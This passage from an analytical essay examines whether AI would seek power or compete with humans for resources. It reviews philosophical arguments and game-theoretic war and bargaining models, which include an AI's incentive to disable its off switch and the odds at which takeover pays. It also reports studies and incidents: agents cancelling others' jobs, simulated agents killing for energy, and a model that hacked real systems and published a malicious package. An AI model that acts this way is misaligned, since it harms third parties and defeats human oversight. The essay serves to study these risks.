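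This is good evidence against the old fear that an AI would take a badly worded request literally because it couldn't work out what people meant. It is much weaker evidence about what an AI would do. A model that gives the right answer in a conversation might still choose differently halfway through a long task, when the harmful option is less obvious than giving everyone cancer and nobody has asked the model to judge it.

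### Is power-seeking inevitable?

Dario Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), criticises an argument from power that doesn't involve counting goals at all. Amodei runs Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. He describes the argument roughly as follows:

1. Developers train AI on a great variety of tasks, such as writing apps, proving theorems and designing drugs.
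2. Gaining power helps with all of them.
3. The AI therefore learns a general lesson. It comes to want power for its own sake, or to reason its way towards power whenever it has a task.
4. It treats the real world as one more task, and seeks power there at our expense.

Amodei objects that pessimists mistake "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for a proof. He thinks people who don't build AI systems every day underestimate how often neat stories about AI turn out to be wrong, especially stories about how it will generalise from millions of training environments.

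He also disputes a hidden assumption, that an AI pursues one narrow goal and works out everything else as a means to it. Amodei says language models pick up a wide range of humanlike motivations, or "personas", from the human writing they are first trained on. Later training seems mainly to select among these personas. It can also teach a model how to go about a task, so the model needn't derive its methods from the goal alone. Trainee accountants, for example, learn to do the books without embezzling, and most never consider taking the client's money to achieve more.

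The third step has another weakness. Training rewards only strategies that work during training. A program that practises proving theorems in a closed environment may have no opportunity to gain power over anyone, in which case it would not learn a power-seeking strategy that it could generalise. It might learn to exploit faults in the environment, which would be worrying for other reasons.

Few of the writers discussed so far claim that catastrophe is inevitable. But Amodei also denies that first principles show misalignment to be even probable, which conflicts with Yudkowsky's view. Gallow quotes Yudkowsky as writing in 2023 that if we build superhuman AI under anything like current conditions, the most likely result is that everyone will die.

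Amodei accepts a more moderate argument: AI systems are unpredictable and have already shown deception, blackmail and cheating, some of their bad behaviour will be persistent and focused, and some of that will be destructive. He suggests that an AI might rebel because it had read many stories in which AIs rebel, or might decide that humanity deserved to die for the way it treats animals. It might conclude that it was in a video game whose aim was to eliminate the other players. It could also be power-hungry by temperament, like a person who enjoys the idea of being an evil mastermind more than any goal the mastermind has.

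None of these cases depends on instrumental convergence or on people and AI needing the same resources. Amodei calls the danger real and thinks addressing it will take work. He also says that AI systems become more coherent over long periods as they improve, because longer tasks require it. This somewhat weakens his own objection, because an AI that pursued one aim steadily for months would be more like the agent in the theorems than today's chatbots are. It might still have learned to respect limits, though.

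### What random desires favour

Gallow grants, for the sake of argument, that an AI's desires are like a random draw from all possible desires. He then asks what a rational agent with such desires would do. He calls the agent Sia. A "world" in his model is a way that everything could turn out, and Sia's desires assign a number to each world. "Random" means three things:

- Nobody has any reason to expect one world to satisfy Sia better than another.
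- A world is as likely to exceed the average by a given amount as to fall short of it by that amount.
- Learning how much Sia likes one world reveals nothing about how much she likes any other.

If Sia's desires are random and she makes a single decision between two options, the chance that she prefers either one is exactly 50%, however the decision is set up. For example, if she can either seize a power station or leave it alone, and she makes no further choices, there is a 50% chance that she prefers to seize it.

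With more options, or with choices still to come, Gallow finds three biases.

An act that leaves less to chance is more often the best available, and also more often the worst. This is because the expected value of an act that could lead to many different worlds averages over all of them, so it tends to be middling. The effect can be modest. In one illustration, Sia chooses among three acts with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%.

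Suppose that Sia will later choose between two prizes, and that changing her desires now would make her certain to pick the first. Changing them leads to one world, while keeping them lets her choose the better of two others. If all three worlds have the same range of possible values, keeping her desires lets her reach the best one in two cases out of three.

**Having more choices later.** Suppose somebody offers Sia a different prize each day for ten days, and the game ends when she takes one. Under the same assumption, the first prize is her favourite in one case out of ten, so she waits in the other nine.

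The last bias resembles the one in the power-seeking theorems, but Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, better technology or greater intelligence. If Sia's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to collect resources would delay the milk. Making herself more intelligent could leave more to chance, since she can't predict what she would do afterwards.

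He illustrates the difference between options and survival with Russian roulette. At each stage Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round that has a one-in-six chance of killing her. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Only one plan starts with the safe option, but many start with a round and stop at different points. If her desires are random, she is therefore much more likely to play than to take the safe option.

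The result depends on how much detail Sia can care about. Gallow lets her care about the whole course of events, so she might prefer surviving two rounds of roulette to surviving three, or prefer dying to either. If she cared only about something she had to be alive to achieve, each round would just be a risk. He defends including this detail because a real agent could care about it. For example, an AI that loves calculating pi might not want to stop calculating to conquer the world. That is fair, but developers usually train AI to produce some result, and an agent that wants a result has more reason to stay alive than Sia does.

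Gallow also denies that keeping options open means getting rid of people. A future without humans might offer Sia fewer choices, because other agents tend to force decisions on her, just as a chess player has no more moves to make once the opponent goes home. People could also be useful to her, depending on what she wants. And even if random desires made her somewhat more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening, she might still be unlikely to do either. People asked to pick a number up to a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but hardly anyone chooses either.

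*The Veto Variable* (2026) tries to avoid the problem of random desires. From assumptions about the agent's persistence, and without assigning probabilities to goals, it derives that people's ability to override an AI is a disadvantage to the AI whatever its goal. It concedes, however, that you cannot make a prediction from the direction of an incentive without knowing its size. Thorstad found much the same gap between finding money useful and robbing a bank.

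Other philosophers have questioned steps that Gallow accepts. He considers the preservation of desires the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, but *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that an agent can be instrumentally rational without preserving its goals. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom's thesis needs an account of what it means to promote a goal, such as making the goal more likely to be achieved, and disputes whether the existing accounts can support a dangerous form of convergence.

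### When more power is more attractive

Tarsney thinks that Thorstad and Gallow have mostly shown that instrumental convergence lacks support, rather than shown that it is false. He tries to supply some of that support by representing an agent's situation as a decision tree. Some branches depend on the agent's choices, others on chance, and each path ends in an outcome. A plan for the whole tree gives each outcome a probability, and he calls this set of probabilities a lottery. An agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

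His random agent is less specific than Gallow's. Every rearrangement of its values is equally likely, no set of values is ruled out in advance, and it isn't indifferent between all outcomes. He then proves results about a random agent choosing between two positions:

| What the more powerful position offers | Will a random agent choose it? |
|---|---|
| Every lottery the other offers, and at least one more | More likely than not |
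| A range of lotteries that extends beyond the other's in every direction | Almost certainly |
| Every lottery the other offers after the outcomes swap names, and at least one more | At least as likely as not |
| A range that extends in every direction beyond the other's after the outcomes swap names | More likely than not |

"In every direction" means that, for any result the agent could have got from the weaker position, it can now get a little more of whatever it prefers. Extra money, energy or computing power might do this. Survival also fits the table, at least roughly, because an agent that survives can usually do nothing and get the same result as if somebody had destroyed it. Free information fits too, because an agent can always ignore what it learns.

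The third row is weaker because a choice between unattractive options may be worth little. Suppose one restaurant gives you pizza with probability 1/2, curry with probability 1/3 and soup with probability 1/6. A second restaurant lets you choose between two lotteries. One gives you pizza with probability 1/3 and curry with probability 1/2, and the other gives you pizza with probability 1/6 and curry with probability 2/3. Both give you soup with probability 1/6. If you prefer pizza to curry, you will go to the first restaurant, and if you prefer curry, you will go to the second. A random customer is equally likely to go to either, even though only the second offers a choice.

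Tarsney admits that the positions in the table are rare, since most real decisions open some possibilities and close others. He also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can tell us which one a random agent is more likely to choose. His proof works for any number of outcomes from three upwards. With four, it compares these two kinds of power:

- *A veto.* The agent rules out one outcome, and each of the other three has a probability of 1/3.
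- *A boost.* The agent raises one outcome's probability to 1/2, and each of the other three has a probability of 1/6.

| | Chance of a good outcome with the veto | Chance of a good outcome with the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Easily pleased agent (three outcomes are good, one is bad) | 100% | 83% |
| Hard to please agent (one outcome is good, three are bad) | 33% | 50% |

The easily pleased agent wants the veto and the other wants the boost. If we don't know which kind of agent we have, we can't predict which it will choose. Assuming that every rearrangement of an agent's values is equally likely doesn't help, because no rearrangement turns one kind of agent into the other. To predict the choice, we would have to know something about how training gave the agent its values.

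The problem largely disappears if the agent can get absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever the agent's goal, no position is better than this. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, so a random agent may take large risks to get it.

The chance of success an AI needs before it will attempt a takeover depends on what it can expect otherwise. Suppose the best outcome is worth 1 to the AI and the worst is worth 0. If it takes over successfully, it can expect 0.99, and if it fails, it gets 0. An AI that can expect 0.6 without attempting a takeover will attempt one if the chance of success is above about 61%. If it can expect only 0.1, a chance of just over 10% is enough, but if it can expect 0.95, it needs a chance of about 96%.

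Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence predicts most about AI systems with a good chance of near-absolute power. It may predict little in a world with many powerful parties, where nobody can hope for total control and pursuing power means running great risks or giving up a quiet life. Carlsmith similarly conceded that the case for danger is much simpler if takeover would be very easy. Neither of them treats easy takeover as sufficient for danger, since a well-aligned AI might use its power for our benefit. Tarsney also offers no argument that real AI systems will have random goals.

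An AI might also object to seeking power, as honest people object to theft. Tarsney suggests that if we knew nothing about an AI's goals, we would have no reason to think it more likely to be averse to power than to love it, so the overall tendency to seek power could survive. But developers can try to train an AI to be averse to power, and then we would know something about its goals.

Even an AI that sought power wouldn't necessarily take it from anyone. Tarsney imagines friends who all want mushrooms and green peppers on a pizza, and who are so deferential that any of them could get a different topping just by suggesting it. Each has absolute power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. They become rivals only if they want different toppings and stop deferring to each other, because then one friend can be sure of getting anchovies only if the others can't prevent it.

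## Does the danger depend on scarcity?

Some people fear AI because resources are scarce, and others because power is useful for almost any goal, so they disagree about what would make AI safer. The table below changes one condition at a time. "Scarcity" has its everyday meaning here rather than its economic one.

| What changes | If the danger comes from scarcity | If the danger comes from the usefulness of power |
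|---|---|---|
| Energy becomes abundant | Most of the danger goes away. | The danger remains. The AI may have a use for the extra energy, and people can still interfere with it. |
| AI still depends on human labour | Conflict is unlikely, because people produce what the AI needs. | The AI has a reason to keep workers alive, but also a reason to control them. |
| The AI's goals are easily satisfied | There is little danger, because the AI needs little. | There is less danger, but the AI still has a reason to stop anyone who might get in its way. |
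| People can switch the AI off | There is less danger, because people can end the competition. | The AI has a reason to disable the switch. People are safer only if it can't. |

Someone who feared only scarcity would want more power stations, more efficient chips and limits on how much electricity AI may use. Someone who feared only power-seeking would care much less about the electricity supply. They would want developers to work on the AI's goals, test whether it accepts correction, and keep it away from anything that can switch it on or off. Both would welcome an AI with modest goals.

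Some measures would reduce the danger from scarcity but increase the danger from an AI that doesn't depend on people. For example, a solar farm in the desert that robots build, run and repair would ease any shortage of electricity, but it would also give an AI a supply of energy that no human worker could cut off.

### An AI that still needs people

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers argue in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023) that AI's dependence on us makes conflict unlikely. They list three ways one species has caused another's extinction: competing with it for resources, hunting it, and changing its environment. They say none of these applies to current AI, which can't maintain itself without people to supply energy, raw materials, chips and networks. A superintelligence would presumably understand this and try to preserve us, because it would need us as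 we need the plants that make oxygen.

They allow one exception. If machines did all the mining, shipping and chipmaking, and built all the power stations and data centres, a superintelligence might decide that people were "superfluous or a drain on resources". They expect full automation to take a long time, and describe each major step towards it as a checkpoint where people could intervene.

An AI that killed the people who run its power stations would soon run out of electricity. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that AI would attack us as soon as it became clever enough. But dependence protects us only while it lasts, and an AI that makes long-term plans has a reason to end it. Until then it might cooperate with us, just as an employee who plans to start a rival firm may work hard for years while she saves the money.

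The comparison with plants is also less comforting than it sounds. People need plants, so they decide which ones grow and where, and they have cleared forests to plant wheat. An AI that needed electricians would have a similar reason to control them. It would also need only some of the world's eight billion people.

Checkpoints help only if people are willing to stop automating when they reach one. A company that automates a mine may save money immediately, and no single mine or factory determines whether an AI still needs people. Richards and colleagues consider whether an AI could persuade people to build what it needed, and answer that the best response is to combat manipulation by today's AI systems. That seems sensible, but it doesn't show that a superintelligence would fail to persuade anyone.

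In the Late Devonian period, more than 350 million years ago, plants diversified rapidly and changed the atmosphere, which may have helped to wipe out three quarters of all species. Richards and colleagues use this example to show that the more intelligent species doesn't always win. It also shows, though they don't draw this conclusion, that one group of living things can destroy others without competing with them for anything.

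### Goals that are never finished

If an AI no longer needed us, whether it competed with us would depend on how much it wanted. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Both could get what they want if everything were a red cube, but both projects take energy. If either might fail for lack of it, the two people are probably rivals.

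More energy would end a rivalry between two people if each had a project that needed only a limited amount. If each project takes 60 units and there are 100, at least one will fall short, but with 120 units both can finish. If the two people want to go on to other planets and then other galaxies, no fixed amount is enough.

Grace mentions easily satisfied goals and goals about the near future as exceptions. She also doubts that AI will pursue its goals single-mindedly. A thermostat that took every opportunity to keep a room at 68°F would upgrade the house, pay for research and build "a vast mining empire", whereas an ordinary one just turns the heating on and off. Grace thinks there is plenty of room between these extremes for AI that does useful work without looking for every possible way to do more. Customers may prefer such AI, just as many employers prefer staff who stick to the rules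 over staff with surprising ideas about how to help the company.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky argues that companies won't settle for an easygoing AI. If one went off to the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would consider it a failure and build another. Solving hard problems such as curing cancer takes persistence, so training an AI to solve them also trains it to be persistent. He gives the example of Stockfish, a chess program that defends every pawn even though it has no feelings. A version that gave away a pawn or two once it was sure of winning would be no simpler to build. Even an AI that avoided effort might build a more persistent one to do its work.

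Stockfish plays chess persistently, but it never tries to acquire more computers, because it considers nothing outside the board. A company that wants persistent AI may therefore get one that works tirelessly at its task and has no use for the resources of the rest of the solar system. However, Yudkowsky's conclusion doesn't require every superintelligence to be insatiable. If just one were, and nothing could stop it, we would still lose our sunlight, even if all the others were moderate.

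### What it would cost to spare us

Even an insatiable AI might leave us alone if it gave up very little by doing so. The Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the sun's output. An AI that surrounded the sun with solar panels could leave a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth and still collect more than 99.9999999% of the energy. Some optimists conclude that the solar system is big enough for everyone.

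Yudkowsky compares the AI to the businessman Bernard Arnault, who had about $170 billion. To him, $77 was the same fraction of his fortune as the sunlight that reaches the Earth is of the Sun's output. Arnault could easily send you $77, but his wealth is no reason to think he wants to. Likewise, the size of the solar system doesn't give an AI a reason to care about the Earth.

If the AI did care about us, even a much smaller solar system would have enough energy to support us. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people use 800 gigawatts, roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Growing their food takes far more energy, but that sunlight is already enough.

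In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argued that an indifferent AI would take even the Earth's small supply of energy. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave similar figures in a comment on the post, but he disagreed about what they imply. He guessed that killing us would increase an AI's resources by between a billionth and a trillionth, so even a tiny preference about whether we lived or died would outweigh the gain. A trillionth of humanity's yearly income is about $100, and people would give up far more than that to protect the environment or to respect gods they don't believe in. Christiano expects an AI's preferences to be messy too, so he sees no good reason to be confident that it wouldn't care about us at all.

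Scarcity affects how much an AI must care about us before it will spare us, but no amount of energy protects us from an AI that doesn't care at all. An AI that gives no weight to our survival will take the Earth's sunlight however little it gains. One that considers our survival worth a billionth of the sun's energy will let that sunlight reach us, because it is less than half a billionth of the sun's output. If energy were scarcer, the AI would have to care more. For example, an AI that could collect only the sunlight reaching the Earth might have to give up a large share of it for our farms and forests.

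Soares replied that a real AI, unlike the indifferent one in his post, was moderately likely to care slightly about something *like* humans, but not necessarily about us as we are. People who set out to preserve nature might redesign it so that wild animals suffered less, and an AI might similarly replace us with something it liked better, which Soares would count as killing us.

Another commenter objected that an AI could take the rest of the universe and still leave us a small share. The objection matters because most people care more about whether their families survive than about who controls other galaxies. But humanity would still lose nearly all its influence over the future, which many researchers would count as an existential catastrophe.

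Christiano thought an AI takeover had about a 50% chance of killing billions of people. He thought this was more likely to happen because AI systems fought each other and seized what people had in order to win than because an indifferent AI had a use for our resources. A delay of a few days makes almost no difference to how much energy there is in the long run, but it could decide which AI gets it. An AI barely strong enough to defeat us might also kill many people during the takeover, for example by carrying out a threat. Or it might have a preference that conflicts with our survival, such as wanting to turn the Earth into a giant data centre.

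He also thought an AI might kill many people as a side effect of industrialising as fast as it could, much as the Devonian plants may have killed other species by changing the air. He guessed that keeping the Earth livable would slow the AI down by about a month.

A war between AIs would bring back competition for resources, but the war itself would create the shortage. Armies have often taken farmers' horses even where horses were plentiful in peacetime. Soares doesn't expect a long fight over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage.

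### Would it pay to trade with us?

An AI that didn't care about us might still keep us around if we were useful. Suppose an AI and a person can each make computer chips or cook meals, and the AI wants both. The meals stand for any work the AI wants done.

| | Chips per hour | Meals per hour | Chips given up to cook one meal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| Person | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The AI is better at both tasks, but it gives up more chips for each meal it cooks than the person does. Both can gain by trading at a rate between those two amounts, such as one chip per meal. In an hour, the person can cook two meals and swap them for two chips, instead of making one chip. The AI gets two meals for two chips, instead of giving up four chips to cook them itself. Economists say the person has a comparative advantage in cooking.

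This calculation leaves out the land, water and energy needed to keep the person alive. An hour of human work provides two meals, which saves the AI at most four chips, even if it pays nothing for them. If the AI could turn an hour's supply of those resources into ten chips, it would gain six by taking them and cooking its own meals. At one chip per meal, it gains only two chips from the trade, so it would do better without the person if the resources were worth more than two.

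Yudkowsky uses the horses that cars replaced to make this objection. Comparative advantage applied to those horses too, but a horse's work doesn't always pay for its hay. He says the theory assumes everyone's labour goes on existing. He also mentions the Europeans who took Native Americans' land, which may have been worth more to the Europeans than trade with its owners.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the legal scholar Salib and the philosopher Goldstein (2026) argue, more hopefully, that an AI's time may become so valuable that it will leave less valuable tasks to people, even if it could do them better. In the example, if the AI learned to make 1,000 chips an hour but could still cook only 50 meals, it would give up 20 chips for each meal it cooked. An hour of human work would then be worth 40 chips, ten times as much as before.

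But if the AI became ten times better at both tasks, it would still give up two chips to make a meal, and an hour of human work would still be worth four chips. Meanwhile, it might be able to make ten times as many chips from the person's land and energy. Better AI could therefore make people more or less worth keeping, depending on which tasks it improved at.

An AI could also buy our resources, which might suit it better than a war that would destroy some of them. Salib and Goldstein point out that such trade would protect us only until the AI had bought what it wanted. After that, unless people had something else to offer, the AI would do best to seize whatever they had left.

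Abundance would reduce the danger. If an AI had more land and energy than it could ever use, supporting people would use up nothing it needed, and even a little useful work would make them worth keeping. Resource-competition accounts are strongest on this point, since the case against trading with people depends on the resources used to support them.

### Why rivals who could share might still fight

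Two rivals can usually do better by sharing than by fighting, because fighting destroys some of what they want. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), Goldstein applies a standard bargaining model to people and AI. He limits the model to AI with roughly human-level power, because a vastly stronger AI would not need to bargain with us.

In the model, two sides want shares of a pot of resources worth 1. If they fight, side A wins with probability p and side B wins otherwise. The war destroys a fraction d of the pot, and the winner takes the rest. On average,

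A gets p(1 − d), and B gets (1 − p)(1 − d).

If war would destroy a fraction d of the pot, the two sides together can expect only 1 − d from fighting, so there is always a way to divide the whole pot that both would prefer to war. For example, if each side has an even chance of winning and war would destroy 20% of the pot, each expects 40% from fighting, so both would prefer an equal split.

The total amount of resources makes no difference as long as both sides always want more. If there were a thousand times as much energy, each side would stand to gain or lose a thousand times as much, so their reasons to share or fight would be the same.

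One cause of war is disagreement about who would win. If people think they have a 70% chance of winning and the AI thinks it has a 60% chance, people expect 0.56 from the war above and the AI expects 0.48. That adds up to 1.04, which is more than the whole pot, so no division would satisfy them both. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely between people and AI because AI's abilities are hard to measure, there has never been such a war to learn from, and many people may assume that machines will always be docile.

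Even if both sides agree about the odds, they may not trust each other to keep a deal, especially when one side is getting stronger. Suppose the pot produces one unit a year for ten years. People have a 60% chance of winning a war this year but only a 10% chance from next year on, and a war would again destroy 20% of what remained.

- If people attack now, they can expect 4.8 units and the AI can expect 3.2. Both would do better to split everything equally and get 5 each.
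- Next year, however, the AI could expect 6.48 of the remaining 9 units by fighting, so it would no longer accept half of them.
- The most that people could hope for from peace is therefore the whole of this year's unit and 2.52 units later, which makes 3.52.

People do better by attacking now, and an AI that foresees this has a reason to attack first. The war happens even though both sides would have preferred an equal split they could rely on.

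Bargaining over an off switch is even harder, because the deal changes who is stronger. If an AI agrees to let people keep the switch, it has less bargaining power next time. Goldstein compares this to a dispute over high ground, where whichever country gets the land also gets a military advantage.

A war might also go further than either side wanted. Goldstein notes that human enemies often keep their wars within limits that both can recognise, such as stopping at a coast or not using nuclear weapons. An AI may have no cities, civilians or territory, so limits that applied equally to both sides would be hard to find.

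Salib and Goldstein's paper describes a situation in which an AI and humanity would fight even if both knew all the odds. Each side can either attack the other, which means trying to disable it permanently, or ignore it. The first number in each cell is the AI's payoff and the second is humanity's.

| | People attack | People ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
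| AI ignores people | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

The AI and people each get more by attacking, whatever the other side does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have gotten 3,000 each if neither had attacked. Salib and Goldstein chose the numbers for illustration and acknowledge that other assumptions would produce a different game.

Salib and Goldstein give the AI two separate motives for attacking. The first is to stop people from switching it off or otherwise thwarting its goals. Under present law, a company may delete an AI it owns, and Salib and Goldstein expect governments to help the company if the AI resists. The second motive is to get the computing power and other resources that people would use for their own purposes.

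People could promise not to delete the AI, but it might not believe they would keep the promise as AI grew more capable. Salib and Goldstein propose instead that AI systems should have the right to own property, make contracts and sue. An AI could then develop a vaccine in exchange for computing time. Courts could enforce small deals like this one, but they couldn't enforce a promise not to destroy humanity, because no court would be left if it were broken. If each deal has a payoff of 3 for each side, each will have gained more than 5,000 after 1,667 deals, which is more than either could get from a successful attack.

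The prospect of future deals deters an attack only if the AI is very patient. If each deal counts for 0.1% less than the one before, all future deals together are worth only 3,000, and attacking is still the better choice. Salib and Goldstein say discounting would generally just make more deals necessary, but with their numbers this is true only if the discount is below 0.06% per deal. An AI that was growing stronger could also trade peacefully and attack once it was sure of winning.

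If neither side had anything the other wanted, one number in the table would change. Attacking a peaceful opponent would bring no extra resources, and if the attack used up 200, the attacker would get 2,800 instead of 5,000. Each side would then prefer peace if the other was peaceful, because 3,000 is more than 2,800. But a side that ignored an attacker would still end up with nothing, so each would do better to attack if it thought there was more than a one-in-six chance that the other would. An AI whose owners could delete it at any time might think the risk was higher than that.

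## What AI systems have been seen to do

The models in the previous section assume that both sides want more of the same things. Researchers have begun to check what AI agents do when resources are scarce. These agents are language models that can use software tools, such as a calendar or a program that starts jobs on a computer.

### Agents that share a budget

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that work for different people but share one resource. In one of its four settings, between 4 and 16 researchers each ask an agent to run a list of jobs overnight. The jobs share one budget of tokens, the units of text companies use to measure language model use, and the budget is too small for all of them. Agents can start jobs and also cancel or shrink other people's.

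The score is the value of the finished work, as a percentage of the best possible result. These are the averages for two of Anthropic's models, over 22 scenarios for Opus 5 and 25 for Sonnet 5:

| | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent serves everybody | 64% | 32% |
| One agent per person, with messages between agents | 30% | 12% |
| One agent per person, without messages | 7% | 2% |

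Many of the agents did nothing, whereas we would expect them to grab the budget if scarcity made agents fight. As teams grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. Adding a team leader with no jobs of its own improved the results at every team size.

Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models or on the Chinese model Qwen3.8-max killed or shrank somebody else's job without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such takeovers usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, perhaps because the takeovers cut less important jobs. Sonnet 5, one of the models being tested, also judged which takeovers lacked consent, so the exact counts depend on its judgement.

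In another setting, a fully booked clinic, an agent could fit in an urgent patient only by moving somebody's routine appointment and finding that person a new time. Agents often left the routine appointments in place when they should have moved one. When Opus 5 agents missed an urgent patient's deadline, they had usually booked the patient for a later day. After Paliskara and colleagues told the agents to accept no substitute for a same-day visit, to act on information from other callers and to book before ending the call, the success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3%.

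*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes a related failure in groups of nine agents with eight jobs to complete. One model's groups completed 6.00 jobs on average. The average fell to 5.12 when every agent in a group saw the same number in its instructions, and rose to 7.25 when each saw a different number. The agents asked for one of the options almost equally often with shared and with different numbers (160 and 158 times out of 216), so their problem was poor coordination rather than greed.

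Neither account of AI danger predicted that agents would leave a scarce resource unused. The resource-competition account fits the takeovers better, but the agents needed tokens only to finish their users' jobs. This is closer to the dispute over data centres, in which people compete for electricity and use the machines as tools.

### Agents that can starve

In other simulations, agents need the resource to stay alive. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) adapts Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation in which simple programs compete for resources on a grid. Each agent uses one unit of energy per step if it stays put and two if it moves, and it dies when it has none left. It can gather energy, share it, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. The instructions describe the world and the possible actions but don't tell the agent to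 survive.

When energy was abundant, agents reproduced and shared. In the harshest test, Masumori and Ikegami put two agents next to each other with 20 units each and no food anywhere. They ran this test with two sets of instructions, one of which presented the situation as a game:

| Model | Attacked, ordinary instructions | Attacked, "game" instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% |
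| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% |
| Five other models, including two Claude models | 0% | 0% |

Of the experiments described here, this one best fits the resource-competition account, because some agents that could share when resources were plentiful killed other agents when resources were scarce. One wrote to its victim, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive." However, the percentages are all multiples of a sixth, which suggests only six trials per model and set of instructions. GPT-4o's 83.3% would then be five attacks out of six. If the wording had made no difference, a gap as large as GPT-4o's would still appear by chance in about 8% of such experiments. The models tested are also old now.

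Scarcity can't be the whole explanation, because five of the eight models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83.3% of trials. Masumori and Ikegami think the models absorbed survival habits from the human writing they first trained on. The experiment doesn't test this, but it is plausible, since stories about starving strangers who could attack each other are familiar.

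In a further test, Masumori and Ikegami told agents to fetch treasure. GPT-4o obeyed every time when the path was safe, but only a third of the time when it had to cross lethal poison. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro obeyed every time in both cases. GPT-4o's refusals may reflect a survival instinct, but an agent that cared only about treasure would also refuse if it expected to die on the way. Masumori and Ikegami also mention reports of AI systems resisting shutdown.

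### Looking for money to buy a phone number

One documented case of an AI seeking money without being asked came from an accident. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July that Claude models had accessed three organisations' systems without authorisation during tests. Nine days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment.

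In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and published a longer analysis, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. In each test, the model had to break into a fictional company's computer and find a secret piece of text. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access.

The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5. It had read that somebody at the fictional company would regularly install a certain software package, which didn't yet exist. Its plan went roughly like this:

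1. To get the secret, it would publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed.
2. To publish there, it needed an account, and for that it needed an email address.
3. To register an email address, it needed a phone number.
4. To get a phone number, it needed money, so it tried to use credentials for online payment services and looked for cryptocurrency.

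The model failed to get any money, but it found a free email service that PyPI had not blocked. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. One of them leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's live database.

The argument from power predicts this pattern. Nobody had mentioned money, and the model was not competing with anyone for it and showed no sign of ill will. It sought money only as a means, as Omohundro's chess robot does when it robs a bank to pay for chess tutors. But it sought only enough to pay for a phone number, and Anthropic found no sign in any of the four incidents that a model had goals beyond its task, coordinated with other agents or tried to hide what it was doing. This is evidence that an agent may pursue something useful at other people's expense, but it falls far short of showing that most agents would disempower humanity.

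Mythos 5 kept writing that the internet it had reached was a simulation, which could mean that the incident was a misunderstanding. To test this explanation, Anthropic showed the evidence to separate copies of the model one piece at a time, and they classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified the evidence as real in only three cases. Anthropic also re-ran the model from just before it chose its plan, with stronger evidence that the internet was real. The share of runs in which the model wrote that the internet might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead with the plan stayed at about 45%.

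So far this resembles the chess robot, whose decisions give no weight to anyone else's welfare. Unlike the robot, Mythos 5 abandoned its original route to PyPI in every run when told outright in a message that it was on the public internet. In 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated way to publish the package instead. Reminding it which systems it was allowed to touch stopped it 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next step, but only 40% of the time if it had taken three steps since the reminder. Some of the behaviour seems to have come from a tendency to continue what it had started, because an agent that had simply calculated that hacking was the best means would have no obvious reason to respond like this.

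The other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised its target was a real company but assumed the attack was allowed as part of the test. It was much less likely to continue when Anthropic added clues that the attack was not allowed. An unreleased research model stopped once it realised its environment was real, but it carried on in most re-runs. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after being unable to abort its task.

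These tests were unusual because they asked for hacking and ran without the safeguards that Anthropic builds into its products. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious. But the configuration mistake doesn't entirely explain the behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions online. In a simulated copy of the PyPI case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time.

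AI Beat's *What RLHF Actually Recruits* summarises a benchmark that gives a rough idea of how common such shortcuts are in more ordinary tasks. Ten leading models broke a rule to reach their goal 5.1% of the time. Two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of the violations, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 for none. Blocking the permitted route, as happened to Mythos 5 when it couldn't register an email address, made more difference than raising the stakes.

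### Learning to please the grader

An agent can also learn a useful strategy without working out why it is useful, if training rewards the strategy. Cohen and Hutter predicted that a sufficiently advanced agent would come to pursue its reward instead of what its designers wanted. Critics replied that it might decline to pursue reward, much as a monk refuses narcotics.

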